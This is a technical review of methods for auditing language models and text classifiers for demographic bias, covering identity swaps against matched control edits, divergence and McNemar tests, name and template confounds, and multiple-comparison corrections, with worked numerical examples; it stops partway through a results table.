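The condition closest to the small edits in a fairness test removed each punctuation mark with a probability of 30% and put the text in lower case with the same probability. This altered 16% of the words on average. Across all four judges, 197 decisions changed from neutral to biased and 56 changed the other way. A milder version removed one punctuation mark in ten and left the capitals alone, which altered only 2.4% of the words. It changed 116 decisions from neutral to biased and 46 the other way, so missing punctuation was enough to produce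 the imbalance. Most of the changes in both versions probably came from the two less stable judges.

Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to read a whole response to see that it is neutral, but can pick a person from a single readable fragment. In one of their examples, the response names only one of the two people and says there is no information about her stamina. If typos obscure the rest, her name may be the clearest part left.

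Llama's preference for the second person named may explain much of its result. On clean text, it chose that person about twice as often as the first. In the combined condition, 258 of its 288 changes from neutral to biased went to the second person. The researchers didn't repeat the test with the names in reverse order, so a tendency to default to the second option could look the same as a reaction to the people.

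"Fabricated" is a strong word for these changes, because the experiment shows only that a judge called a response neutral and then called an edited version biased. Nobody checked whether the first decision was right, whether the new choice matched the stereotype, or whether people would still read the edited responses in the same way. For questions about disability or age, the names don't indicate which person the stereotype would target.

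The three open models ran without random sampling, so their flips came from the edits. There is no published figure for how often GPT-5.4's decisions flip when the same text is run again. Its flip rate was about 2% in every condition, regardless of how many words had changed, as we would expect if many of the flips came from variation between runs.

The 3,822 responses come from only 42 questions, each with 91 pairs of names. When the researchers counted by question in the combined condition, changes from neutral to biased outnumbered changes from biased to neutral in 41 questions for Llama, with one tie. For Qwen the count was 39 to 1, with two ties. For Gemma it was 14 to 6, which isn't statistically significant.

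The edits also affected some topics more than others. In the combined condition, 10.2% of neutral decisions on questions about religion changed to biased, compared with 4.2% for gender and 3.7% for age. An audit of untidy text could therefore overstate how much worse the bias is for religion than for gender, though these differences come mostly from the two less stable judges.

### Informal wording that lowers the score

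Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) found in *Unmasking Style Sensitivity* that informal language reduced the bias measured with CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 pairs of sentences that are almost identical except for the group they mention. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a language model assigns that sentence the higher probability, and 50 counts as unbiased.

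A language model reworded the sentences informally, for example changing "highly skilled in CAD engineering" to "really good at CAD engineering", and three people checked the meaning and corrected errors. The informal versions lowered each of the eight tested models' average scores, by 4.07 to 8.33 points. Replacing the final full stop with an exclamation mark had little effect, between −1.33 and +0.70 points.

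The two studies' results go in opposite directions, perhaps because their tests score random choices differently. On CrowS-Pairs, a model that chose at random would score 50 and count as perfectly fair, so instability lowers the score of a model that favors stereotypes. For example, if a model prefers the stereotype in 65% of pairs and rewriting makes 40% of its preferences random, its score drops to 59 (0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 50). In FABLE, a judge that chose at random would pick one of the two people two times in three, and each such pick would count as biased, so instability can raise the bias score.

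Random choices can't explain all of the FABLE result. If half of a judge's decisions were neutral to start with, random choices would produce two changes from neutral to biased for every change in the other direction. GPT-5.4's ratio of 1.3 to 1 is below that, but Llama's ratio of 120 to 1 is far above it.

The CrowS-Pairs results give some support to this explanation. Formal rewriting also lowered the average score of all eight models, by 1.72 to 7.75 points. If informality itself reduced bias, formality shouldn't have had the same effect. Both kinds of rewriting may have introduced small differences between the two sentences of a pair that had nothing to do with the group. The studies also differ in that Zhao and colleagues measured the probability of fluent sentences, while Ryu and colleagues measured decisions about damaged ones.

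The informal versions also moved Mistral 7B from sixth to second most biased model. This jump in rank overstates the change, because the models in fourth, fifth and sixth place were originally within 0.21 points of each other. With 1,508 pairs, sampling error alone is about 2.4 points in either direction, so the original order of these three meant very little.

In the same study, Zhao and colleagues used a t-test to compare the probabilities of two sets of sentences. Values above about 2 are usually significant. For race, the model OPT-6.7B had a value of 1.25 when both sets used the original wording and 1.93 when both were informal. When only the non-stereotyped sentences were informal, so that both the wording and the group differed, the value was 8.59. The researchers interpret such high values as a strong bias effect. But comparing the original stereotyped sentences with informal versions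 of the same sentences gave 6.31, even though the group stayed the same. Auditors who reword a test therefore need to reword both sides of each pair in the same way.

### When the bias stays but the refusals change

If a developer trains a model to do well on a published fairness test, the model might look unbiased only with the test's exact wording. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) used rewording to look for this in two commercial models, GPT-6 Luna and Jev-1.14. Both models return a probability for each label on a list instead of writing text.

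The models rated the intelligence of the residents of 500 places on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9. There is no correct answer, so an unbiased model's ratings should be unrelated to how poor a place is. Wongso and colleagues used infant mortality as a measure of poverty and calculated its correlation with the ratings. A correlation of −1 would mean that the ratings fell steadily as infant mortality rose, and 0 would mean no relationship.

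Jev-1.14's correlation was between −0.72 and −0.76 with map coordinates and between −0.83 and −0.90 with place names, whatever the wording. GPT-6 Luna varied more:

| Wording | Correlation, coordinates | Correlation, place names | Refusals, coordinates | Refusals, place names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.48 | −0.62 | 10% | 12% |
| Reworded introduction | −0.41 | −0.42 | 4% | 21% |
| Paraphrased topic | −0.58 | −0.60 | 0% | 8% |
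| Scale from 1 to 5 | −0.21 | −0.31 | 17% | 17% |
| Reversed scale | −0.49 | −0.01 | 61% | 36% |

The bias remained in nine of the ten combinations, so neither model seems to have learned to look fair only on the published wording. Refusals changed the most. When 0.0 meant the highest level of intelligence, GPT-6 Luna refused to rate 61% of the places from their coordinates, up from 10%.

Refusals can make a bias look smaller. The study's main bias score multiplies the correlation by the average spread of the ratings and by the square of the share of questions answered. With coordinates, GPT-6 Luna's correlation was almost the same on the original and reversed scales, but its score would shrink from about −0.039 to −0.010, mostly because of the refusals. The correlation is also limited, because it covers only the places the model agreed to rate. An auditor should report the refusal rate beside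 either figure, both overall and for each group.

A reversed scale may also confuse a model. To check this, Wongso and colleagues included questions with known answers, on temperature and infant mortality. GPT-6 Luna still answered these well, so confusion does not obviously explain its correlation of −0.01. Jev-1.14 failed on infant mortality with the reversed scale, although its intelligence ratings kept their usual pattern.

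### Templates that are more familiar for some groups

Rewording a test can't reveal a problem that every version shares. Most templates state the group outright, which English texts do more often for some groups than for others. Writers in countries with a White majority tend to mention race only when a person isn't White, so "a Black president" is a more familiar kind of phrase than "a White president", which is usually shortened to "a president". Linguists call this difference markedness.

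Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* that template wording distorts fairness tests. They trained each of ten language models five times to classify sentiment, then tested them on templates naming six racial and ethnic groups. One set consisted of neutral job descriptions, such as "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics."

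On the set with the widest range of templates, most of the ten models mislabelled positive or neutral sentences about White people as negative more often than the average for all groups. All ten also mislabelled neutral or negative sentences about White people as positive less often than average. Six models that were prompted to classify the sentences, without being trained for the task, showed a similar but less certain pattern.

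They doubt that the models are really biased against White people and suggest that the unfamiliar wording causes the errors. That explanation fits the results for White people, but many models also made similar errors on sentences about African Americans, whose race writers do tend to mention. Unfamiliar wording can't easily explain those errors, which may reflect a real bias or have another cause.

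Some templates may also change meaning depending on the group named. One positive template is "It was a splendid show of RACE heritage." With "White", the sentence would make many readers think of white nationalism, so a classifier could reasonably label it negative. Such a phrase could cause errors because its associations are well known rather than because it is rare.

Kohankhaki and colleagues present markedness as a hypothesis. Testing it directly would probably require training a language model from scratch on text that mentions race equally often for every group. As an easier option, they propose adding a version with no group term, such as "a CEO" beside "a White CEO", or one with a placeholder such as "[RACE]". Neither is a neutral baseline, because the model may already associate "a CEO" with a White man, and "[RACE]" is rarer in ordinary text than any of the terms it replaces.

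## Comparing an identity swap with a control edit

An auditor can make two edited copies of each text instead of looking for a neutral baseline. One copy has an identity swap, which changes the group, and the other has a control edit, which changes about as many tokens in a way that shouldn't affect the decision. If the swap moves the classifier's output further than the control edit does, the classifier is reacting to more than the fact that the text changed.

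### The test step by step

Yang and colleagues ran this test on several datasets. An auditor of a text classifier can follow much the same steps:

1. Draw a sample of texts that mention a group, and remove those where the group could affect the correct class.
2. Make the identity swap in each text and measure its size, which is the number of token changes divided by the original number of tokens.
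3. Make a control edit of the same size in the original text.
4. Run all three versions with the same prompt, settings and cleaning steps.
5. For each text, measure how far the output moved after the swap and how far it moved after the control edit, and take the difference.
6. Test whether the average difference is above zero.

The test compares the two edits within each text because a text near the threshold may flip after either one. For step 4, Bellibatlu and colleagues also recommend mixing the versions in random order, so that if a company updates its model halfway through the test, the update affects all the versions alike.

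One text in the study by Yang and colleagues is a 58-token message from a woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token, as does the control edit, in which GPT-5.2 replaced "somewhat" with "fairly" in "a somewhat intense ache". The researchers measured the size of each paraphrase and had the model retry, up to 50 times, until it was within half a percentage point of the target.

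The sizes of the two edits matter because larger edits flip more decisions. The researchers had GPT-5.2 paraphrase 100 patient descriptions to different degrees, then asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each patient could manage at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and those that changed 60% flipped 14%. When the question was whether the patient should visit a clinic, the rate rose from 5% to 13%. An auditor could therefore miss a real effect by comparing a one-word identity swap with a rewritten paragraph, or find an effect that has nothing to do with the group by comparing a long identity rewrite with an added comma.

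Small edits are easy to match. When the target was at most 5% of the tokens, 153 of 157 paraphrases were within the tolerance. When the target was above 20%, only 43 of 196 were, and all the others changed too little. Most identity swaps change only a word or two, so matching is mainly a problem for tests of style or dialect.

### Choosing the control

Suppose the original text is "My gay neighbour fixed the fence" and the identity swap replaces "gay" with "straight". An auditor could use any of these controls:

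| Control | Example | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical re-run | The same text again | The model varies between runs | The model reacts to any edit |
| Case or punctuation edit | my gay neighbour fixed the fence | The model reacts to tiny changes of form | The model reacts to any new word |
| Matched paraphrase | My gay neighbour repaired the fence | The model reacts to new words in general | The model reacts to any new word in that position |
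| Fixed irrelevant sentence | It is Tuesday. My gay neighbour fixed the fence | The model reacts to any extra text | The model reacts to replaced words |
| Non-demographic word in the same slot | My tall neighbour fixed the fence | The model reacts to any new word in that position | The model reacts to how rare the group's word is, or to whether the text names a group at all |

An identical re-run is always worth including because it requires no writing and no judgement about meaning. A fixed sentence takes almost as little work, but its size is the same for every text and rarely matches that of the swap. The last control is the closest to an identity swap but the hardest to choose, because every word has its own associations.

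In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, Kong (2026) tested a search model that scores how well a professional profile matches a question such as "Who is an experienced doctor?" Swapping one person's name for another's changed the score by 11.4% on average, compared with 1.5% for swapping numbers and 13.7% for substituting invented strings. An auditor would therefore conclude that names have an unusually large effect if the only control was numbers, but not if it was invented strings. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only five swap pairs and the sentences weren't fully matched. Invented strings are also an imperfect control for names, since they remove a recognisable name from the profile.

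An auditor can swap names within a group to measure how much of an effect comes from changing a name at all. In their emergency-room study, Young and Matthews replaced "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", both names for Black women. They also changed the patient's gender while keeping the name. DeepSeek V3.1 still gave the female version the less urgent level 1.57 times as often as the male one, compared with 2.15 times when the name changed too. For Gemini 3 Flash, the ratio was 1.00 when only the gender changed and 1.34 when both changed. Changing the gender alone therefore seems to be enough to affect DeepSeek, while Gemini's difference appeared only when the name changed too. Keeping the name also creates unusual patients, such as a 59-year-old man called Keisha, which could affect the answers.

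Bellibatlu and colleagues included two controls of the last kind in their small trial with four medical cases. One added an irrelevant detail, the patient's eye colour. The other added an invented nationality, to check whether the model reacts to rare words. They would count a difference between groups as credible only if it exceeded the largest effect of any control. Adding the eye colour flipped two of 24 decisions, adding the invented nationality flipped one, and repeating the original description flipped five. These numbers are too small to compare the controls.

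The control also has to use the same texts as the swap. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) had eleven language models make decisions in ten areas, such as whether to interview a job applicant. Demographic swaps flipped 2.2% of decisions. In 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or one synonym, about 5% flipped. The researchers treat 5% as the noise level and conclude that protections against demographic bias are broadly effective. But the control pairs appear to have used different texts from the demographic test, and those texts may have been closer to the decision threshold. If the noise level for the texts in the demographic test was only 1%, more than half of the flips in that test could have been real reactions to the demographic group.

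Their second test comes closer to a matched control. For each text, they made 20 random word substitutions of the same length and in the same place as the swap, which shows how easily that text flips much better than a single control does. They then counted the texts where the swap had more effect than the average substitution, and took a share above 55% as evidence of bias. As published, this rule can't work, because a text can count only if the swap flipped it. The share therefore can't be higher than the flip rate, and no model had an overall flip rate above 7.7%. Comparing the swap's flip rate with the average rate for the 20 substitutions would avoid this problem, though random substitutions can also change a text's meaning.

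### A placebo word that left the group effect in place

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, gave five language models a multiple-choice test. They inserted "White", "Black" or the non-demographic word "standing" before the people mentioned, without changing the rest of the text or the correct answer. The table shows the change in F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that counts both missed and wrong answers. A positive number means the model did better.

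| Model | White | Black | standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Chat | +0.065 | +0.174 | −0.020 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner | +0.034 | +0.118 | −0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.016 | +0.201 | −0.036 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.011 | +0.016 | +0.022 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.002 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Average | +0.025 | +0.102 | −0.008 |

In three of the five models, adding "Black" had a much larger effect than adding "standing", so the presence of an extra word can't alone explain the effect of "Black". In the two Qwen3 models, none of the three words had much effect.

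"Black" and "White" are capitalized and "standing" isn't. But if the capital letter caused the effect, "White" should have had about the same effect as "Black", and its effect was only a quarter as large on average. A more serious weakness is that the researchers tried only one placebo. "Standing" can clash with its sentence, for instance if the people are walking in a park, and another word might have given a different result. The effect is also an improvement, so it shows that these models treat questions about Black people differently, but not that they treat Black people worse.

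### Gender and style in medical questions

The 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter version on the same 919 questions. It changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, and the difference between the two edits was significant (p = 0.038). A small effect of gender is easier to detect when paraphrasing alone changes fewer answers. The evidence is still weak, because the researchers tested two models with two measures each, and neither of the larger model's results would remain significant after a correction for four tests.

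In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues reanalysed MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions that an earlier study had used to argue that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. They asked two sizes of Llama 3.1 three yes-or-no questions about each patient, on managing at home, visiting a clinic, and needing resources such as laboratory tests. They edited the descriptions by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or by adding uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") or colourful language ("really", exclamations).

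Four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change gave 120 comparisons with a matched paraphrase. Only five were significant, all for colourful language in the smaller model, where that edit flipped 17 percentage points more answers about managing at home than the paraphrase did. None of the gender comparisons was significant.

The result depended heavily on the control. When the researchers compared the same edits with a fixed sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment", many effects of colourful and uncertain language became significant. But those language edits typically changed more than half of the tokens, so the short sentence was far too small a change to serve as their control. The gender edits had no significant effect even against this weaker control.

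Edits appeared to have an effect most often when they were compared with identical re-runs. For each of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the researchers compared ten answers to the original text with ten answers to the edited text. In 14 combinations, the answers differed by more than the variation between runs could explain. Only two of these 14 also showed a significant effect when the edit was compared with a paraphrase. Two of the other 12 were gender swaps in the larger model, so an auditor who had compared the edits only with re-runs would have reported that the model was sensitive to gender. The two tests used different statistics, which may account for part of the drop from 14 to two.

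A test that rarely finds an effect could be too insensitive. To check this, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped 87% of the time in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one, far above the rates for paraphrases. They also asked the same question after making the patient one year older, which should have no effect. In the smaller model, four of the five measures found none and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046). These checks show that the test can detect a very large effect and usually finds none when the change is irrelevant, but they don't show how well it detects effects of a realistic size.

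### Measuring changes in score

Because the flip rate misses changes that don't cross the threshold, Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities themselves. Their main measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the set of class probabilities for the original text, Q the set for the edited text and M their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

where each sum runs over the classes. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the model was certain of one class before the edit and certain of another afterwards.

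Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "toxic" from 0.95 to 0.85. The average is 0.90 for toxic and 0.10 for non-toxic, and the divergence is 0.021. Another edit lowers the probability from 0.52 to 0.48, for a divergence of 0.001. At a threshold of 0.5, only the second edit flips the decision, although the first edit's divergence is about 18 times as large.

Every text contributes to the average divergence, including those far from the threshold. This helps most when nearly all the decisions are the same. Llama 3.1 8B classified 99 of the 100 patients as needing further resources, so few decisions were likely to flip. When Yang and colleagues simulated edits with effects of known size, the divergence reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate usually missed.

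For each text, the auditor subtracts the control edit's divergence from the identity swap's. A paired t-test then divides the average difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of texts. With a large sample, a result above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level if the auditor is testing only whether the swap has the larger effect.

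To compare flip rates, the researchers use a bootstrap that resamples the texts 1,000 times. In each sample, they subtract the control's flip rate from the swap's. The p-value is the share of samples in which this difference is zero or less. The resampling has to keep each text together with both of its edited versions, or the test loses the advantage of pairing.

Divergence has no direction. A large value may mean that the model favours women, that it favours men, or that it reacts unpredictably to gender. To measure direction, Yang and colleagues use log-odds, the raw number for one class minus the raw number for the other (the quantity d in the earlier example of comments without their opening capital). They code a swap as +1 if it makes the person female and −1 if it makes the person male, and fit the equation

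change in log-odds = β × direction + random error

where the change is the swapped version's log-odds minus the paraphrased version's. If β is negative, changing a person from male to female lowers the log-odds.

They applied this to 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Qwen3-32B classified each person as a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, and the chance of seeing a shift this consistent without a real effect was far below one in a billion. Yet the gender swap flipped decisions only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. Most biographies make the profession obvious, and their log-odds were typically 15 or 20 units from the average, so a shift of half a unit rarely changed the decision.

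If the model gives a biography a 50% chance of belonging to a professor, however, a shift of −0.5 lowers that chance to 38%. The same bias could therefore change many more decisions in a system that sorts ambiguous applications than it did in this test.

The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, had about the same shift. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, its extra flips were no longer significant (p = 0.093), but the divergence and the log-odds still showed a clear effect. An auditor who saw only the labels would probably have called this model unbiased.

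### Equal flip rates, different directions

Auditors who have only labels can still measure direction by counting the flips in each direction separately. In a constructed example, an auditor tests 1,000 comments about straight people. The identity swap replaces "straight" with "gay", and the control edit replaces one other word with a synonym.

| Edit | Flips to toxic | Flips to non-toxic | Flip rate | Net change towards toxic |
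|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity swap | 40 | 20 | 6.0% | 2.0 points |
| Control edit | 30 | 28 | 5.8% | 0.2 points |

The flip rates are almost the same, so a comparison of rates would find nothing. But twice as many comments became toxic after the identity swap as became non-toxic. McNemar's test checks whether such an imbalance could be chance. If the group made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the test calculates

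(b − c)² / (b + c)

For the identity swap, this is 20² / 60 = 6.67, which corresponds to p = 0.010. An exact calculation for 60 coin tosses gives p = 0.013. For the control edit, it is 2² / 58 = 0.07, or p = 0.79.

A significant result for the identity swap and a nonsignificant one for the control edit don't prove that the two edits differ. Their net changes differ by 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 3.9 points if the two sets of flips are independent. The test therefore gives good evidence that the swap pushes comments towards a toxic label, but weaker evidence that it does so more than an ordinary change of wording would.

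A better design starts with 500 comments about each group and swaps in both directions. If any new word makes a comment look slightly more toxic, the one-way design would show that effect only in the versions with "gay", where it would look like bias. Swapping in both directions would affect both groups equally, so the effect would cancel out. A feature that always accompanies one group, like the capital letter in "Muslims", would still not cancel, so the auditor would need a control with the same feature.

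In Yang and colleagues' analysis of pain treatment, the result depended on the control edit. They changed patients from White to Black, but not the reverse, and tested only whether treatment became less likely. For the old model GPT-2 Large, the p-value was 0.999, so the shift went strongly the other way, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.002. But the control paraphrases may have caused this shift by making treatment less likely themselves. With a fixed sentence as the control, the shift was less than a third as large and well within the range of chance.

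Real models can also have very different flip rates and directions. In Young and Matthews' emergency-room study, Nemotron 3 Super flipped more than three times as often as DeepSeek after the gender swap. But Nemotron's flips were almost balanced, with the female version getting the less urgent level 0.92 times as often as the male one. The net difference was about 1.8 percentage points against men, compared with 4.4 points against women for DeepSeek. A hospital that chose the model with the lower flip rate would have picked DeepSeek, which had the larger gender gap, though Nemotron's instability might have been a good reason to avoid it anyway.

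### Effects that cancel across texts

A test of direction can also miss biases that cancel out. For example, a classifier that sorts job applications might favour men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs. If the sample has equal numbers of applications for both kinds of job, the flips in each direction may balance, and McNemar's test will not detect the bias.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also tried McNemar's test in their simulation of group effects. With 300 cases, the test detected the effect 94% of the time when all the probabilities shifted in the same direction. When half shifted the other way, it gave a significant result only 5% of the time, hardly more often than when there was no effect.

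Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the size of each change and ignores its direction, so it can detect effects that cancel out in a directional test. An auditor with access to scores should therefore run both kinds of test. If the swap causes a larger divergence than the control but no overall shift in one direction, the auditor should then test the direction separately for each topic, job or template. The auditor should choose these categories before seeing the results, because with enough categories, some will show an imbalance by chance.

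Changes can also cancel within a single text. The search model in Kong's study adds up a separate score for each word of the query. For the query about an experienced doctor, a profile scored 2.47 with the name Neha and 2.72 with Jasmine, even though the Neha version scored slightly higher on the word "doctor". Most classifiers don't split their scores this way, so an auditor normally sees only the total.

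### When the test is too strict or too weak

The most common objection to a paraphrase control is that paraphrases can change the meaning. Replacing "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense" may suggest a little more pain, which could justify a change in a medical model's decision. The control then flips some decisions for good reasons, and the identity swap has to flip more to show a significant difference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against treating a nonsignificant result as proof of no effect.

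A paraphrase can also be the same size as the identity swap but change information that matters more to the decision. Changing the description of a patient's pain alters something the decision depends on, while the patient's gender should be irrelevant. Auditors can limit this problem by having people read the control edits that caused flips, mixed with some that didn't, and judge whether each edit changed the correct class. They can also report results for a mechanical control, such as a change of punctuation, alongside the paraphrase. If the swap has a larger effect than the mechanical control but not than the paraphrase, the report should call the result ambiguous.

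If an auditor requires an identity swap to flip more decisions than a paraphrase does, they can also miss a small bias that always hurts the same group, because under the floor formula such a bias barely raises the flip rate. The auditor therefore also needs a test of direction, which checks whether the swap consistently hurts one group.

Yang and colleagues' analysis of DiscrimEval may have missed a bias of this kind. DiscrimEval consists of 70 scenarios in which a model makes yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request. Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of a yes were on average 1.00 higher for a Black person than for a 60-year-old White man, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 73%. None of the 14 differences in gender, race or age was significant relative to matched paraphrases. But here the researchers tested only the size of the changes. If the paraphrases moved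 the log-odds just as far but in both directions, while mentioning a Black person mostly raised them, a test of direction might have found a real difference.

Small samples make these effects harder to detect. In the simulation by Bellibatlu and colleagues, McNemar's test detected the one-way shift 94% of the time with 300 cases, 44% with 100 and 15% with 50. In the constructed case above, where 6% of pairs flip and the net change is two percentage points, an auditor would need about 1,200 pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result. MedPerturb has 100 descriptions, so its lack of significant gender effects rules out only fairly large ones.

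Running many comparisons creates the opposite risk. Out of 120 independent tests at the usual 5% level, about six would be significant by chance. Yang and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. They applied it to groups of 12, so a result needed a p-value below about 0.004. Basu and Chakraborty had 330 tests and used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method. It ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. That result and all those ranked before it count as significant, and on average at most about 5% of such findings should be false. Auditors can reduce the risk by choosing one main measure and a few important comparisons in advance.

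An auditor without access to scores can still use McNemar's test, which needs only one label for each version but usually requires more texts than a test based on scores. If the model samples its answers at random, the auditor can estimate the probabilities by running each version repeatedly. Ten runs of three versions of 1,000 texts take 30,000 calls, and each estimate is still rough. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, repeated runs add no information, and the money is better spent on more texts.

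Even a significant result doesn't prove that a decision is unfair. Some texts, such as "That's so gay", do belong in a different class after the swap, and the test doesn't separate justified changes in the decision from unjustified ones. A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that a classifier is fair either, so the auditor should report the range of group differences consistent with the data. If that range runs from 1 point in one group's favour to 5 points against it, the test hasn't found a bias, but a serious one is still possible. To claim that any difference is too small to matter, the auditor needs an equivalence test with a limit chosen in advance.

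## Checking that a remaining difference belongs to the group

An identity swap may change a classifier's decisions more than a control edit does, and McNemar's test may show that the changes mostly go in one direction, but the cause could still be one odd name, a word the model has rarely seen, or test sentences that differ between groups. An auditor can check for these by using several names and terms for each group, giving every group the same templates, looking for the same direction across templates, and comparing explicit group labels with names. If no difference remains, the auditor still needs an equivalence test with a stated margin to claim that there is none.

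### Several names and terms for each group

In 2019, Prabhakaran and colleagues tested how much a single name can change a toxicity score by replacing a pronoun with the name of a controversial public figure in 1,000 comments from each of four online sources. On Reddit comments, some names raised the average score by more than 0.03 and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Comments generally scored higher with the names of politicians and actors than with those of musicians and athletes.

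Shifts this small can still change many decisions. Of the comments that the model labeled toxic before or after the researchers inserted a name, roughly 10% to 40% got that label in only one version, depending on the threshold.

A model can learn a public figure's reputation from its training data, and even ordinary names carry hints about age, class and region. In their pain study, Young and Matthews traced Gemma 3 12B's lower ratings for White men almost entirely to the name Greg Baker. If that had been the only White male name in the test, the audit would have reported a disadvantage for White men in general. The researchers didn't formally test the gap between the two White male names, so it may be due to chance.

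Running the same names on more texts doesn't solve this problem, because an odd name is odd in every text. If the average effects of individual names have a standard deviation of s, and an auditor compares k names from one group with k from another, the difference has a standard error of at least

s√(2/k)

Suppose s is one percentage point of the false-positive rate. Even with unlimited texts, the standard error is then 1.4 points with one name per group, 1.0 with two, 0.4 with ten and 0.2 with fifty.

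The number of names also limits the strength of the evidence. To test whether a gap could be due to chance, an auditor can reshuffle the names between the two groups in every possible way and count how often the gap is at least as large as the one observed. Two names per group allow only six arrangements, and swapping the groups in the most extreme one gives an equally large gap, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/6, or 0.33. Four names per group allow 70 arrangements, and the lowest possible p-value is 0.03. An auditor who wants to generalise from the tested names to the group therefore needs at least four names for each group.

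Group terms vary in the same way. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services that score texts for hate speech or toxicity by replacing terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones, such as "gay" with "straight". Scores were on average 0.24 higher with "gay" than with the dominant term, but only 0.05 higher with "LGBTQ+". An audit that used only one of these terms could have reported a severe or a slight bias, depending on the term.

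### Names that a model has rarely seen

If all the names from one group are rare in a model's training data, testing more of them won't show whether the model is reacting to something it associates with the group or only to the names' rarity.

Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, looked for this in four widely used tweet classifiers. They started with 8,891 random English tweets and replaced people's names with common names from different countries, making 50 random versions of each sentence per country. The table gives the change in the number of tweets in three of the classes, compared with the original tweets:

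| Names from | Negative sentiment | Anger | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +5.4% | +2.7% | +23.5% |
| India | +7.9% | +8.7% | +10.0% |
| Poland | +3.4% | −2.4% | +9.5% |
| Morocco | +4.2% | +60.3% | +2.0% |

Replacing names in tweets with Indian names increased the number of negative predictions by 7.9%, but British names also increased it, by 5.4%. Much of the increase with Indian names therefore seems to come from replacing a name, whatever the new name is. The researchers suspect that a random name makes a tweet slightly unnatural, and they recommend comparing the results for different countries with each other rather than with those for the original tweets.

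The hate-speech column makes the changes look larger than they are. For British names, the hate class grew by 23.5% while the much larger non-hate class shrank by only 0.2%, which implies that about one tweet in a hundred was originally in the hate class. The increase in anger for Moroccan names is much larger than for any other country in the study. A few unusual entries in the Moroccan list could cause this, so an auditor should check the results for each name before attributing the increase to nationality.

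Barriere and Cifuentes measured familiarity using perplexity, which is higher when a language model gives a text a lower probability. Among versions of the same tweet that differed only in the name, higher perplexity went with a lower score for positive sentiment. The link was consistent but weak, with an average correlation of −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

Familiarity doesn't explain all the results either. British names are presumably the most familiar of the four sets, yet they increased hate-speech predictions the most.

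An auditor can separate the effect of a name's rarity from the effect of its nationality by adding uncommon names from the majority group. If rare English names lower the sentiment score as much as Indian names do, the model is probably reacting to rarity. Someone called Lakshmi gets the lower score either way, but the cause affects how a developer would fix it. Training on a wider range of names might fix a problem with rare words, while a learned association between India and anger would need different data.

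### The same templates for every group

Comparisons between groups are easier to interpret if every group appears in the same sentences. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) show how much this can change a result, using HateCheck, the set of hate-speech test sentences about seven groups. Of the 553 HateCheck templates that mention a group, 421 exist in the same form for all seven (325 hateful and 96 not). The other 132 exist only for some groups, mostly because they test slurs with no equivalent for the rest.

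The researchers measured each group's excess error, which is its error rate minus the average error rate of the other groups on the same templates. With T templates and seven groups, the excess error of group g is

Δ_g = (1/T) Σ_t [ e_tg − (1/6) Σ_h e_th ]

where e_tg is 1 if the classifier is wrong about template t with group g and 0 if it is right, and h runs over the six other groups. Wang and Song calculate it separately for hateful templates, where the errors are false negatives, and for non-hateful ones, where they are false positives.

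Suppose there are three hateful templates. A classifier misses the first only when it is about women, which contributes 1 to the excess false-negative rate for women. It misses the second for women and three of the six other groups, which contributes 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. It misses the third only for immigrants, which contributes 0 − 1/6 = −0.17. The average is 0.44, or 44 percentage points. A template that the classifier misses for every group contributes nothing, because its difficulty doesn't depend on the group.

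The excess errors of all the groups add up to zero. If a classifier does badly on one group, the other groups get negative values even though the classifier doesn't favour them. An auditor should therefore read a small negative value alongside the plain error rates.

Four language models classified the sentences in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful texts) above 0.95. These were the excess false-negative rates for women:

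| Model | Excess false negatives, women | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 8.3 points | 5.4 to 11.2 |
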